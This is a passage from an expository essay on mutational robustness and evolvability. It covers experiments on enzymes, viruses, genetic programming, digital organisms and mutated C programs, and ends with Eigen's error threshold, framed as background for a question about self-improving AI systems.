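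Robustness therefore rose first, and the new colour evolved faster as a result. However, robustness did not precede all adaptation, because it arose through selection for bright yellow, which favoured proteins that fold well. Yellow fluorescence had nearly doubled by the end of the first phase. The two colour mutations also spread through all twelve populations, including those that had lost more than 95% of their yellow fluorescence over four rounds without selection, so here too robustness affected the speed of adaptation but was not required for it.

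A third experiment used a whole virus, φ6, which infects bacteria. When two or three φ6 particles share a cell, a working protein from one can make up for a faulty protein from another. In earlier work, Paul Turner's group had evolved some φ6 populations whose particles shared cells and others whose particles mostly infected cells alone. After 300 generations, the viruses that mostly infected cells alone tolerated mutations better. In *Robustness promotes evolvability of thermotolerance in an RNA virus*, McBride, Ogbunugafor and Turner (2008) started 24 populations, each from a single virus, using 12 viruses from each group. Every fifth generation, they heated the populations to 45°C for five minutes, which stops about 80% of ordinary φ6 particles from reproducing.

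Both groups began with about 14% survival. After 50 generations, survival had risen more in the populations with robust founders, and a difference of that size would arise by chance only 1.6% of the time. *Evolvability and robustness in populations of RNA virus Φ6* (Goldhill, Lee and colleagues, 2014) also found that robust populations of the virus adapted faster to heat.

The result has two weaknesses. Harmful mutations had reduced fitness by about 11% on average in the robust viruses and 32% in the fragile ones. This difference was statistically significant in the full set of 60 viruses, but not in the smaller sample of 24 taken from it. Each group of 12 also came from only three original populations, so any other difference that had evolved between those populations might explain the result.

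### Viruses that adapted faster when less stable

Other virus experiments support the opposite conclusion. Strobel, Horwitz and Meyer (2022), in *Viral protein instability enhances host-range evolvability*, studied λ, a virus that attaches to bacteria at a receptor called LamB and can evolve to use a second receptor, OmpF. They took a virus that had evolved this ability and removed one of the seven mutations in its attachment protein. The resulting virus could no longer use OmpF and was less stable than the original λ. They found two single mutations that each restored its stability.

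All six populations of the unstable virus regained the use of OmpF within two days. Most populations of the two stabilised viruses had not done so after ten days, and those that succeeded took at least six. Strobel and colleagues then engineered more variants by changing a single amino acid. In total, seven of the eight stable variants adapted more slowly than the unstable virus. The unstable virus needed one mutation to use OmpF, while the slow variants needed two, one of which typically made the protein less stable again. Strobel and colleagues propose that a loosely folded protein takes more than one shape, that one of the rarer shapes can bind the new receptor, and that stabilising the protein suppresses that shape.

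The unstable virus was only one mutation away from using OmpF, so stabilising it may have reversed some of its progress towards using OmpF. To check this, Strobel and colleagues removed a second mutation from the virus and repeated the test. All six unstable populations adapted within two days, but only one of the six stabilised ones ever did. The virus was still partway there at the start of this test, so the experiment can't show how a stabilised version of the original virus would have fared. They also measured resistance to heat, not the share of mutations that the virus tolerated. One variant was both stable and quick to adapt, though it grew more slowly than any of the others.

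In one experiment, vesicular stomatitis virus had to grow in a new type of cell, and the less robust variants were more evolvable. Whether robustness helps seems to depend on what the improvement requires. The P450 enzyme had to lose some stability to act on naproxen, so it needed stability to spare. The λ protein needed flexibility, which extra stability reduced.

### Where robustness comes from

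Selection can favour robustness directly, without foresight. Suppose three genotypes with the same phenotype form a chain, so that the middle one has two neutral neighbours and each end has one. All other mutations are fatal. A single lineage that keeps its genotype whenever a mutation is fatal will spend a third of its time at each genotype and have 1.33 neutral neighbours on average. In a large population, mutants of the middle genotype survive twice as often as those of the ends. The population settles with 41% of its members at the middle genotype, and the average number of neutral neighbours rises to 1.41. *Evolution favors protein mutational robustness in sufficiently large populations* describes a test of this effect with P450 enzymes, which had to maintain only a minimum level of activity. Robustness increased when the population contained many variants, but not when it was uniform.

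Selection for robustness to mutations is usually weak. A mutation that only protects against other mutations helps just the offspring that mutate, and Wagner (2022) points out that a genome often acquires less than one mutation per round of replication. The virus φ6 acquires about 0.067 harmful mutations per generation, so even complete protection from them would raise its number of undamaged offspring by only about 7%, and protection from half of them by about 3%. In *Selection for Robustness in Mutagenized RNA Viruses*, Sanjuán, Cuevas and colleagues (2007) found that the benefit can outweigh slower growth if mutations are frequent enough.

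Selection for evolvability alone is weaker still. It can act only when a beneficial mutation appears, and beneficial mutations are much rarer than harmful ones. The benefit also goes to a later descendant, and until then a gene that only makes improvements more likely has no advantage and can disappear by chance. Conrad's hitchhiking avoids this problem because selection acts on a useful trait that already exists, and the buffering spreads with it. However, *The effect of mutational robustness on the evolvability of multicellular organisms* (Jiang, Kreitman and Reinitz, 2023) reports simulations in which populations whose robustness could itself mutate evolved the level that made them most evolvable.

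Robustness to mutations may also be a by-product of tolerance to environmental stress. All organisms face heat, chemical damage and fluctuating conditions, whether or not they mutate, so selection for coping with these stresses is much stronger than selection for tolerating mutations. Conrad noted that redundancy that stabilises an organism against such disturbances also buffers it against mutations. The P450 experiment supports this, since earlier researchers had selected the stable enzyme for its resistance to heat, and nearly twice as many of its mutants folded. But the two kinds of tolerance don't always occur together. McBride's robust and fragile viruses survived heat equally well at the start, and *On the possible role of robustness in the evolution of infectious diseases* (Ogbunugafor, Pease and Turner, 2010) reports that their survival of ultraviolet light did not differ either.

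The remaining explanation does not require selection. In RNA, most of the robustness comes from the way sequences fold, and the same seems to be true of proteins. *Theory for protein mutability and biogenesis* searched every possible fold of many short sequences in a simple model and found that the most likely result of a mutation was no change in structure. The sequences had no evolutionary history that could have made them robust. Positions on the surface of the folded protein were less sensitive to change than those in the core, so a chain that folds compactly has some positions that can vary.

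These explanations are compatible. Folding provides a baseline of robustness, and stress or frequent mutation can raise it. Only the baseline has to exist before adaptation begins, and evolution did not have to produce it. In an engineered system, it would have to come from the system's material or its designers.

### Protection lets the protected parts decay

Robustness also has a drawback that builds up over time. Frank (2023), in *Robustness and complexity*, calls it the *paradox of robustness*: the better a system protects itself against the failure of its parts, the worse the parts become. Suppose an animal gains a new safeguard against tumours. A mutation that weakens an older safeguard now does less harm, so it is more likely to spread. Once the older safeguards have decayed, losing the new one would leave the population with more tumours than it had before that safeguard appeared.

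A protein called Hsp90 may have had a similar effect. It helps other proteins fold, including some with mutations that would otherwise make them misfold, so these mutations can accumulate unnoticed. Susan Lindquist, who studied Hsp90, emphasised that the hidden variation might become useful in a new environment. Frank emphasises that the cell comes to depend on Hsp90, because losing it would expose all the accumulated faults at once.

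Frank admits that compelling biological examples are hard to find, because one would have to observe the protection arise and the parts then decay. His clearest case comes from engineering. Designers of storage systems used to buy expensive, reliable disks. When they began to spread partly redundant copies of the data over several disks, a failed disk no longer mattered much, so they switched to cheaper disks that fail more often.

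The φ6 viruses come close to the biological example that Frank was looking for. Sharing a cell protected them from their own faulty proteins, and after 300 generations of this protection they individually tolerated mutations less well than viruses that had infected cells alone. A lineage that relies on outside protection may therefore keep working while its own robustness declines, and the decline may stay hidden until the protection fails.

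In Frank's account, each new layer of protection makes the system more densely connected. He speculates, by analogy with deep neural networks, that such systems may be especially good at adapting.

### The order of events in nature

Experiments can impose an order that natural evolution never followed, and there is much less evidence about the order in nature. Some of it comes from reconstructed ancient enzymes. *Thermostable ancestors enabled evolutionary diversification of promiscuous chemical defence enzymes* found that the ancestors of one family of P450 enzymes were highly stable, and that their descendants later specialised in different groups of substances. Stability came before diversification in this family, but the ancestors could also act on an unusually wide range of substances, so their versatility may have mattered as much as their stability.

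Adaptation can also reduce robustness. *Adaptation of turnip mosaic potyvirus to a specific niche reduces its genetic and environmental robustness* states its main finding in its title, and the heat tolerance of some improved P450 enzymes was up to 14°C lower than their parent's. Bloom and colleagues point out that natural proteins are usually only slightly more stable than they need to be. After an improvement that makes it less stable, a protein may therefore need a stabilising mutation before it can tolerate another such improvement. This fits Conrad's account of alternating robustness and adaptation better than it fits a single robust stage followed by a long run of improvements.

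RNA viruses are a harder case for the strict claim that a system can't improve for long until most changes leave it working. *Effects of Arbovirus Multi-Host Life Cycles on Dinucleotide and Codon Usage Patterns* describes them as quite brittle compared with cellular organisms, since most of their mutations are harmful and many are lethal. Yet they adapt very quickly, which the turnip virus paper attributes to their high mutation rates, short generations and very large populations. A single cell infected with φ6 releases about 200 new viruses, so the lineage can survive even if most are defective.

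A lineage can only be so fragile. Two of Strobel's λ variants were apparently too unstable to reproduce, and one of them recovered only after a further mutation, probably a stabilising one. More complex organisms may tolerate less fragility. In Jiang and colleagues' model, where one gene can affect many types of cell, populations were most evolvable at a robustness of about 0.99, compared with about 0.5 in a simpler model. A mutation that improves one trait tends to disturb others that the same gene controls, so adaptation succeeds only if most of those disturbances have no effect.

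The biological evidence therefore supports only a loose version of the claim that robustness came before adaptability. A lineage must already function, and some of its possible changes must be harmless, before it can adapt. Additional robustness often speeds up adaptation and allows some improvements that would otherwise be fatal, but it can arise during adaptation as well as before it. Fragile lineages can also improve if they produce enough offspring to make up for the failures, but not if they get only a few trials per generation.

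## What happens when computer programs are changed at random?

Computer programs allow a more direct test than enzymes or viruses do, because researchers can make thousands of mutants and record what happened to each. Friedberg's attempt to evolve programs failed. Genetic programming, which the computer scientist John Koza named in 1992, has the same aim but works with a population of programs. A run starts with many random programs and scores each on a set of test cases. It then copies the better ones, varies the copies and repeats the cycle for many generations. Such runs have produced working programs and circuits, along with detailed records of how often a random change did damage.

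### Crossover on a small tree

Koza's programs were expression trees, and they varied mainly through *crossover*, which cuts a random piece out of one program and puts a random piece of another in its place. Suppose a run is looking for a formula that gives 1, 3, 7 and 13 when x is 0, 1, 2 and 3. (One answer is x² + x + 1.) The score is the total error over these four cases, so lower is better. Two programs in the population look like this:

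```
Parent A: x*x + x        Parent B: (x + 1) * 2

      +                        *
     / \                      / \
    *   x                    +   2
   / \                      / \
  x   x                    x   1
```

Parent A has a total error of 4, because each of its answers is too low by one. Parent B has a total error of 8. Here are four of the children that A can have when it receives a piece of B:

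| Piece cut from A | Piece inserted from B | Child | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| the last x | x + 1 | x*x + (x + 1) | 0 |
| the last x | 2 | x*x + 2 | 4 |
| the first x | x + 1 | (x + 1)*x + x | 4 |
| x*x | 1 | 1 + x | 14 |

Excluding cuts that replace the whole of A, there are four places to cut A and five pieces of B to insert, which makes 20 possible children. One is better than A and solves the problem perfectly, six have the same score as A, and 13 are worse. Crossing the perfect child with B in the same way gives 30 possible children, of which 25 are worse and five are unchanged. The program became more fragile as it improved because it had more working parts to damage and its score could no longer rise.

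Banzhaf, Nordin and colleagues (1998), in *Genetic Programming*, make the same point with a larger tree that has 19 places to cut. A random cut breaks a useful block of three connected nodes 10.5% of the time. The risk rises to 26% when the block has grown to six nodes, and to 53% at eleven. If the tree then loses all its useless code except one node, cutting at ten of the eleven remaining places breaks the block.

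### How often crossover did damage

In 1995 Nordin, Banzhaf and Francone began to measure these effects in real runs, using programs that were sequences of machine instructions rather than trees. In about 75% of crossovers, the children were less than half as fit as their parents. Measurements on trees gave similar results, and in a system that evolved programs as graphs, fewer than 10% of crossovers produced an improvement. These figures are averages over whole runs, so they don't show changes during a run.

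The changes also tended to do either a lot of damage or none. Nordin and Banzhaf's *Complexity Compression and Evolution* plots the effects of crossover in an early generation. The most common result was a child with at least twice its parents' error, and the second most common was no change.

Crossover was meant to combine good pieces from two parent programs, but after seeing the measurements, some researchers doubted that it did. They compared it with "headless chicken crossover", which inserts newly generated random code instead of a piece of another successful program. Peter Angeline found that the random code did about as well on three sets of problems, or possibly a little better. Banzhaf and colleagues concluded that crossover acted mainly as a very large mutation, unlike sexual reproduction, in which organisms exchange DNA only with their own species and under tight biological control.

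Genetic programming worked about as well as established search methods, even though most crossovers ruined the child program. A population can withstand these failures because the parents' other offspring carry on the lineage. This success counts against the strict claim that a lineage can improve only once most changes leave it working, at least when each trial takes few resources and failures harm nobody else.

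### Why inactive code spread

In 1994 Angeline noticed that many of Koza's evolved programs contained code that did nothing. A program might add zero to a number, negate a condition twice, or include a branch that would run only if 2 were less than 1. Researchers called these pieces *introns*, after the stretches of a gene that a cell cuts out before it makes a protein.

Inactive code doesn't change a program's score, so at first sight selection should ignore it. But it does change what happens to the program's offspring, since a cut that lands in inactive code usually does no harm. Nordin and Banzhaf expressed this as an *effective fitness*:

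effective fitness = f × (1 − p_c × p_d × C_e / C_a)

Here f is the program's ordinary fitness (higher is better), p_c is the probability that the program undergoes crossover, and p_d is the probability that a crossover in working code makes the program worse. C_e is the length of the working code, and C_a is the total length of the program. Suppose f is 1, p_c is 0.9 and p_d is 0.8.

| Working share of the code | Effective fitness |
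|---|---|
| 100% | 0.28 |
| 50% | 0.64 |
| 10% | 0.93 |
| 1% | 0.99 |

A program with twice the ordinary fitness but no inactive code would have an effective fitness of 0.56. It would therefore become rarer relative to a less fit program whose code was nine tenths inactive.

To see whether this happened, Nordin and Banzhaf evolved 2,000 programs to reproduce a polynomial at ten points. They replaced each instruction in turn with one that did nothing, and counted the original as inactive if the program's outputs stayed the same. For the first few generations, fitness improved quickly and program length changed little. Then the working code shrank, which also left fewer places where a cut could do harm. Finally, total length grew exponentially while the working code stayed short. Over the same period, fewer crossovers did damage and more had no effect. Banzhaf and colleagues report that inactive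 code typically made up 40% to 60% of all code in the early and middle parts of a run, and nearly all of it by the end.

The protection depended on the type of change, so a program that tolerates one kind may be fragile to another. The instruction `a = a + 0` is harmless padding under crossover, but a mutation can easily turn the zero into another number. At higher mutation rates, a different kind of padding became common. It shifted the binary digits of one number to the right by the amount in another, and its result often stayed the same when either number changed.

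### Growth without progress

The exponential growth, which researchers call *bloat*, usually marked the end of useful evolution. Once almost every cut landed in padding, crossover only swapped one program's padding for another's, so the children survived but behaved just like their parents. Average fitness in Nordin and Banzhaf's run kept improving during the growth, perhaps partly because fewer children were damaged.

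These runs may simply have found the best programs they could, and the padding may have grown because nothing else was left to select. Banzhaf and colleagues thought the padding could also stop a run's progress early. Late in a run, lengthening a program is easier than improving it, and either change raises effective fitness. In one of their experiments, a higher mutation rate, which often turned padding back into working code, delayed stagnation and led to better solutions. This suggests that at least some of the stalled runs still had room to improve.

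Removing inactive code did not reliably help, however. When Nordin and Banzhaf penalised long programs, this code eventually disappeared, but the run failed to reach an optimal solution because the penalty was too strong.

Other researchers tested the effects of padding by adding it artificially. David Andre and Astro Teller gave programs special nodes that only took up space, and the results were very bad. In *Explicitly Defined Introns and Destructive Crossover in Genetic Programming* (1996), Nordin, Francone and Banzhaf used markers that changed the probability of a cut at each point in a program. The markers could improve fitness, performance on new data and running time, but if the markers' values could rise too easily, evolution soon got stuck on poor solutions. Angeline used similar markers whose values could change only gradually, and his results were excellent.

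Banzhaf and colleagues attribute the difference to where the padding is. When it lies between useful blocks, crossover tends to cut in the padding, so the blocks stay intact and can still combine in new ways. Padding at the end of a program protects the program as a whole, so crossover hardly changes anything that matters.

### Parts that are good to build with

Working code can also become more tolerant of recombination. Altenberg (1994), in *The Evolution of Evolvability in Genetic Programming*, pointed out that crossover copies blocks of code from program to program, so blocks compete just as programs do. A block spreads if programs tend to become fitter when they receive it. Altenberg called this tendency the block's *constructional fitness*. It can be low even when programs that already contain the block perform well, because a block that is essential in one place can ruin a program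 if inserted anywhere else.

Adding a subtree that returns a small number to a sum changes the sum only slightly, and a slight change is more likely to be an improvement than a drastic one. Suppose that inserting such a subtree improves 5% of programs, that inserting another subtree improves only 1%, and that the two are equally common at first. If only improved programs survive, the first subtree makes up five sixths of the surviving insertions after one round and about 96% after two. The programs' parts increasingly come from subtrees that worked well when crossover moved them, even though nobody selected for programs that are easy to modify.

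This requires a system in which the structure of programs can evolve. Altenberg (1994), in *Emergent Phenomena in Genetic Programming*, described the representation in genetic programming as partly emergent, whereas in a classical genetic algorithm the designer specifies it. He also expected code to change from innovative to conservative as a population matures. Presumably, when improvements become rare, the blocks of code that do the least harm spread, which would again lead to bloat.

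Altenberg's argument rests on a mathematical model, but Langdon and Banzhaf later found evidence that fits it, in *Repeated Sequences in Linear Genetic Programming Genomes*. Programs that evolved by crossover were full of repeated sequences, while programs that evolved by headless chicken crossover or other mutations were not. Blocks evidently multiply when programs exchange code, but we can't tell from the repetition alone whether they multiplied because they improved the programs that received them.

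### Circuits with spare gates

Some designers deliberately built neutrality into their systems. In *Cartesian genetic programming*, a method often used to evolve electronic circuits, the genotype is a list of whole numbers. Each logic gate is described by three numbers, one specifying its type and the other two specifying the sources of its inputs. Many gates have no connection to the output, so they can mutate without changing what the circuit does, and a later mutation may connect them. These spare gates should therefore let a circuit drift along a neutral network and make new behaviours easier to reach by mutation.

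Researchers have disagreed about whether neutrality helps. Schulte and colleagues cite an analysis of successful circuit experiments and a set of trials on artificial landscapes with adjustable neutrality, both of which found neutrality beneficial. They also cite a study of robot movement in which neutral periods did not measurably increase evolvability.

*Robustness, Evolvability and Phenotypic Complexity* (Milano, Pagliuca and Nolfi, 2017) showed that whether random changes lead to a working circuit can depend on the rule for choosing which circuits to keep. The circuits had 400 gates and had to report whether the number of ones among five binary inputs was even. Under one rule, a single parent had ten offspring, and the best of the eleven became the next parent. All 30 runs found a perfect circuit, after about 300,000 evaluations on average. Under another rule, 20 parents had one offspring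 each, and the best 20 of the 40 survived. Only 17 of the 30 runs succeeded, although each could use up to six million evaluations.

Milano and colleagues attribute the failures to competition for robustness. With 20 parents, a robust parent's offspring are more likely to keep its score, so its descendants tend to displace those of the other parents. With one parent, all the offspring come from the same circuit, so its robustness gives none of them an advantage.

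The easiest way for circuits to become robust was to use fewer gates. In the 20-parent runs, 95% of mutations were neutral, but only about a tenth of the gates affected the output, and only 0.5% of mutations to those gates were neutral. This kind of robustness made improvement harder, because circuits with fewer working gates could reach fewer different behaviours through mutation (the correlation between the two was 0.89).

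A further experiment supports this explanation. Milano and colleagues let 20 circuits evolve separately and compete only occasionally, and every run succeeded. When they put the circuits into competing groups of two, four or ten, the success rate fell to 84%, 62% and 54%. But the first perfect circuits had about the same number of working gates under both of the original rules (61.0 with 20 parents and 61.8 with one), so small circuits can't be the whole explanation. This comparison does, however, leave out the 13 runs that failed.

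How a system achieves neutrality may matter more than how much it has. Whitacre and Bender (2009), in *Degenerate neutrality creates evolvable fitness landscapes*, simulated a fleet of vehicles, each able to do two of 16 kinds of task. In one version, the fleet had groups of identical vehicles. In the other, the vehicles' abilities overlapped only partly, so that one might carry food and fuel and another fuel and medicine. Each mutation replaced a vehicle, and the rest could then change what they did. Both versions could absorb some changes, but the fleet with partial overlap could reach far more new outcomes, in some cases by orders of magnitude, while plain duplicates added very little. Whitacre and Bender counted the different possible outcomes but did not test whether any were improvements.

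### Programs that copy themselves

Around 1990, the ecologist Tom Ray built Tierra, a world of self-copying programs, and tried to make its programming language tolerant of mutation. In ordinary machine code, an instruction can contain a 32-bit number, so it can have billions of possible forms. Many programs also refer to other parts of their code by numerical address, and a small error in an address can send the program to the wrong place.

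Ray reduced Tierra's instruction set to 32 instructions and removed numerical addresses. A Tierran program jumps to another part of its code by giving a short pattern of markers, and execution moves to the nearest complementary pattern. The jump still works if a mutation inserts or deletes an instruction in between. Tierra started with one hand-written ancestor of 80 instructions and produced shorter self-copiers, as well as parasites that used other programs' copying code. Ray had built in the robustness before evolution began. Finding out how much it contributed to these results would require running the same ancestor in ordinary machine code.

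Nordin and Banzhaf took a simpler precaution with their 32-bit instructions. They let crossover cut only between instructions, so it never produced a program with invalid syntax. In both cases, the designers ruled out many fatal changes, so the remaining changes were more likely to leave a working program.

Avida, the later software world that Elena and Sanjuán used, also has a small instruction set. *The genotype-phenotype map of an evolving digital organism* (Fortuna, Zaman and colleagues, 2017) maps programs of 100 instructions, each chosen from 26 possibilities, which allows about 3 × 10¹⁴¹ programs. A program's phenotype is the set of logical operations it can perform, out of nine, so there are 512 possible combinations.

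Even in this forgiving language, working programs are rare. Fortuna and colleagues had to generate 1.5 billion random programs to find 1,000 that could copy themselves, and none of those could perform any of the nine operations. The 2.5 million single mutants of these self-copiers had only 13 different phenotypes. But populations that evolved from the same 1,000 programs under selection eventually produced all 512 phenotypes, though each of the two rarest appeared in only one population.

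Across the 512 phenotypes, more complex ones were less robust (a correlation of −0.69). Complex operations need more instructions, so in a genome of fixed length fewer instructions are free to change. But single mutations of complex programs also led to a wider range of new phenotypes (a correlation of 0.83). The correlation was the same when Fortuna and colleagues counted only phenotypes with an additional operation, so the wider range wasn't just due to complex programs having more operations to lose. They suggest that complex programs contain more building blocks that mutations can recombine.

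The relationship reversed for whole phenotypes, as it did in Wagner's RNA. Simple phenotypes had more new phenotypes around them in total, because far more programs produce them. The evidence for this reversal is weaker, because Fortuna and colleagues had the necessary data for only 13 phenotypes. They also calculated each total by multiplying the variety around a sample of programs by how common the phenotype was, so much of the correlation may reflect how common the phenotypes are.

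The map suggests that becoming more capable makes a single lineage more fragile, as happened to the small expression tree, unless its genotype also has room to grow. It also suggests that a fragile, complex program can be a better starting point for the next improvement than a robust, simple one, provided that little is lost when a mutant fails.

Strict neutrality also hindered exploration. Fortuna and colleagues tried to walk from one program to another with the same phenotype by changing one instruction at a time while keeping the phenotype intact, but many walks failed. When they also allowed steps that added an unrequested operation, the number of connected pairs of programs rose by 11% for the simplest single operation and by 63% for the most complex.

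### Software that people wrote

Programmers don't usually design software to survive random mutations, and Wagner and Altenberg treated ordinary source code as unable to improve through them. Schulte and colleagues tested the fragility of 22 programs, from short sorting routines to web servers and the text-search tool grep. The programs totaled more than 150,000 lines of C.

In the source-code experiments, Schulte and colleagues used three operators (delete, copy and swap) that always acted on complete statements, which avoids most of the syntax errors that changing letters at random would cause. They also applied the operators to assembly code, the lower-level instructions that a compiler produces from the source.

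On average, 36.8% of the mutants still passed all their program's tests, and the lowest figure for any program was 21.2%. To avoid inflating these results, Schulte and colleagues mutated only code that at least one test ran, and they counted source mutants that compiled to the same assembly code as one.

Weak tests could still account for some of the neutrality, because a test suite may run a statement without checking everything it does. The programs fall into three groups with tests of very different quality:

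| Programs | Share of statements that the tests run | Neutral mutations |
|---|---|---|
| Four sorting routines | 100% | 26.7% |
| Four benchmark programs with 1,608 to 13,494 tests each | 82% to 96% | 29.8% |
| Fourteen production programs | 38% on average | 43.7% |

More than a quarter of mutations were neutral even in the best-tested programs. Schulte and colleagues examined 35 neutral variants of a sorting routine by hand and found that all sorted correctly. Twelve spaced their output differently, ten changed internal values that never affected the result, and six did unnecessary work. The overall average of 36.8% probably somewhat overestimates the share of mutations that are truly harmless, but poor tests don't fully explain the neutrality.

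Individual figures are less reliable than the average. For the audio encoder oggenc, 22% of assembly mutations were neutral under one test suite and 72% under another, even though the second suite had four times as many tests. The two suites ran different parts of the code, so they exposed different statements to mutation. Seven of the fourteen production programs had the same source-level robustness, 33.3%, which would be an odd coincidence among such different programs and may be an artefact of how the team generated or counted the variants.

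The results also depend on which mutation operators are used. In software-testing studies that used a different set of small edits, 6% to 10% of mutants were *equivalent*, meaning they computed exactly the same function as the original. Equivalence is stricter than passing the tests, so these figures don't conflict with Schulte's.

Most of the damaging mutations didn't crash the program. When a sorting routine only had to compile and run to the end, 84.8% of its mutants passed, but only about 27% passed the real tests. More than half of the mutants therefore ran normally and gave wrong results. A system that checks only whether its modified code still runs would accept them.

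Schulte and colleagues also let neutral mutations accumulate. They started with a sorting routine of 175 assembly instructions and built up populations of 100 variants, until each variant was 250 neutral mutations away from the original. The programs became more robust, because robust variants were more likely to have neutral offspring. They also became longer, much as programs do in genetic programming. When they were not allowed to grow beyond the original length, their robustness rose only a little. The experiment did not reward better sorting, so it shows how robustness can build up without any improvement.

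### Repairs among the neutral variants

Schulte and colleagues also tested whether neutral variants can be useful. They planted five bugs in each of 11 programs and wrote a test for each bug. Without using these tests, they generated 5,000 variants of each program that passed all the ordinary tests, then ran the bug tests on the variants. In eight of the 11 programs, at least one variant repaired a planted bug.

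Of the 55,000 variants, 207 (about one in 270) fixed at least one bug, and together they fixed 12 of the 55 bugs. Only 3% of the repairs changed the line that contained the bug, and 88% changed code more than five lines away. These *compensatory* changes kept the bug from taking effect without removing it. Biologists also find that mutations compensate for a fault more often than they reverse it.

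The variants had seemed neutral only because the ordinary tests didn't cover the bugs, much as a mutation can be neutral in one environment and useful in another. A population of neutral variants may contain a repair, but finding it requires a test that covers the bug. The same gap in the ordinary tests would also hide new faults, and the experiment did not measure how many of the 55,000 variants had acquired one.

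The experiment is also weak evidence that more robustness would have produced more repairs, because it didn't compare the programs with more fragile versions of themselves. Comparing the programs with each other is no substitute. The interpreter potion, the database redis and the image library tiff all had a source-level robustness of 33.3%, but variants repaired two of potion's bugs and none in redis or tiff.

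### Errors that never reach the output

William Langdon's later work on why programs tolerate faults suggests that some of this robustness has drawbacks as well as benefits. He found that an error deep inside a program often disappears before it reaches the output, because many operations lose information. For example, the last step of the word counter from the beginning, `len(words)`, keeps only the number of words, so putting the text into lower case doesn't change the answer. Comparisons, rounding and multiplication by zero can hide errors in the same way.

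The effect increases with depth. Suppose that each operation passes on a difference in its input 90% of the time. An error would then reach the output about 35% of the time after ten operations, and about 0.5% of the time after 50. Deeply nested code would therefore be extremely robust, even if every operation were quite sensitive.

An improvement deep inside the program may also fail to change the output. The score then stays the same, and selection can't favor the improvement over a useless change. Tests have trouble finding deep bugs for the same reason. Unlike padding, this deep code may serve a purpose, so a high share of neutral mutations doesn't necessarily mean that a program has useful variants nearby. It can also mean that the tests detect very little of what happens inside the program.

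### Where robustness helped

To show that robustness helps programs improve, an experiment must compare improvement across programs that differ in robustness. The trials with artificial padding come closest. They are evidence for moderate protection between working blocks and against protection that is too easy to accumulate. In Milano and colleagues' circuits, competition for robustness clearly made success less likely. Schulte's repairs show that neutral variants can contain improvements, but not whether a more robust program would have had more of them.

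Bloat and the lengthening sorting routines are evidence only that the programs became more robust. A program that tolerates changes leaves more working descendants even if none of them is better, so a lineage can keep becoming more robust after it has stopped improving.

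## Can testing, exact copies and foresight do the work of robustness?

The main objection to the claim that self-improvement needs robustness is that AI systems have advantages organisms lack, and that these make robustness unnecessary. A computer can copy files without error, developers can test a new version before anyone relies on it, and a competent editor can choose a change it expects to help. Genetic programming already used exact copies and tests, so it could tolerate crossover ruining most of the offspring. To judge the objection, it helps to know first what happens to a lineage without any of these advantages.

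### The error threshold

A lineage that copies itself imperfectly can lose its best version even while selection favours that version. The chemist Manfred Eigen introduced the idea in *Selforganization of Matter and the Evolution of Biological Macromolecules* (1971), and *Adaptation in simple and complex fitness landscapes* (Jain and Krug, 2006) contains a short derivation.

Suppose that one sequence of N letters, the *master sequence*, leaves W offspring for every one that any other sequence leaves. Copying gets each letter wrong with probability μ, so a copy is perfect with probability (1 − μ)^N, or about e^(−μN). Errors that happen to restore the master sequence are rare enough to ignore. If the master sequence makes up a share x of the population, its perfect copies amount to W·e^(−μN)·x in the next generation, out of a total of Wx + (1 − x). The share stays the same from one generation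 to the next when

x = (W·e^(−μN) − 1) / (W − 1).

This is above zero only if

μN < ln W.

Beyond this *error threshold*, the population cannot keep the master sequence. With W = 2 and one error per thousand letters, the sequence can have at most 693 letters. Doubling its advantage to W = 4 allows 1,386 letters, and each further doubling adds another 693. Copying ten times as accurately allows ten times the length, so improving accuracy raises the limit far more than increasing the advantage does. Organisms with long genomes copy more accurately. Jain and Krug list a virus with 4,500 letters that makes 6.5 errors per genome, whereas the bacterium *E. coli* has 4.6 million letters and makes 0.0025 errors per genome.

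*Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) describes a paradox about the origin of life that follows from the threshold. Early molecules had no enzymes to correct copying errors, so they had to stay short. But a short molecule cannot hold the instructions for making such enzymes.

*Quasispecies Made Simple* (Bull, Meyers and Lachmann, 2005) explains that at the error threshold, a genotype more robust to mutation replaces the fittest one, but the population survives. The population goes extinct only when even its best genotype leaves fewer than one intact offspring per parent. Hintze's self-copying programs risk only extinction, because none of their faulty copies could reproduce and displace the original. Since 43 of 60 copies were exact, each program has to make about 1.4 copies on average for the lineage to last. If errors were equally likely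 at every byte, a program ten times as long would produce an exact copy only 3.6% of the time and would have to make 28 copies on average.

Robustness relaxes the limit because some errors then do no harm. Schuster and Fontana, in *Chance and Necessity in Evolution*, repeated the calculation for a phenotype instead of a single sequence. If Q is the probability of a perfect copy and λ is the share of faulty copies that still have the phenotype, the phenotype persists when

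Q + λ(1 − Q) > 1/W.

With W = 2 and λ = 0.3, Q can fall from 50% to 29%, which allows a genome about 1.8 times as long. If λ is more than 1/W, which is one half here, the formula sets no limit. The formula is too generous because it gives a copy with twenty errors the same chance of failing as a copy with one. If instead each error separately has a 30% chance of being harmless, the genome can be only about 1.4 times as long. Some limit then remains unless every error is harmless.

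Saakian, Biebricher and Hu (2011), in *Lethal Mutants and Truncated Selection Together Solve a Paradox*, think that neutrality helps even less. In the neutral networks they consider realistic, it shifts the threshold by only a few percent. The exception is a genome with a stretch that has no effect on fitness, because less of the genome then has to be correct. They found that the threshold rises far more when many mutants die and every sequence with more than a certain number of errors dies too, because dead mutants cannot compete with the original. An acceptance test should help in a similar way, since a rejected version leaves no descendants.

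*Rigorous mathematical analysis of the quasispecies model* (2017) states that the simple formula applies only when one sequence is fitter than all the others and the others are equally fit. Jain and Krug show that if every error lowers fitness by the same factor, there is no threshold and some of the population always keeps the master sequence. A threshold appears when the first few errors do the most damage. Software is probably like this, because a program that already crashes cannot get much worse. *Mutation-selection dynamics and error threshold in an evolutionary model for Turing Machines* (2011) applies the idea to evolving programs. It adds that a finite population always loses the master sequence eventually, but that the expected time until this happens grows by several orders of magnitude once the mutation rate drops below the threshold.

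### Survival of the flattest

When errors are frequent, selection can favour a worse performer that tolerates them better. *Evolution of mutational robustness* (Wilke and Adami, 2003) explains this with two strains. One mutation in ten is harmless in strain A and one in five in strain B, and all other mutations are lethal. Strain A copies itself 1.5 times as fast as strain B. A strain's growth is its copying speed multiplied by the share of its offspring that survive.

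| Offspring that mutate | Growth of A (fast, fragile) | Growth of B (slow, robust) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.37 | 0.92 |
| 50% | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| 100% | 0.15 | 0.20 |

The slower strain wins once more than about 91% of offspring mutate.

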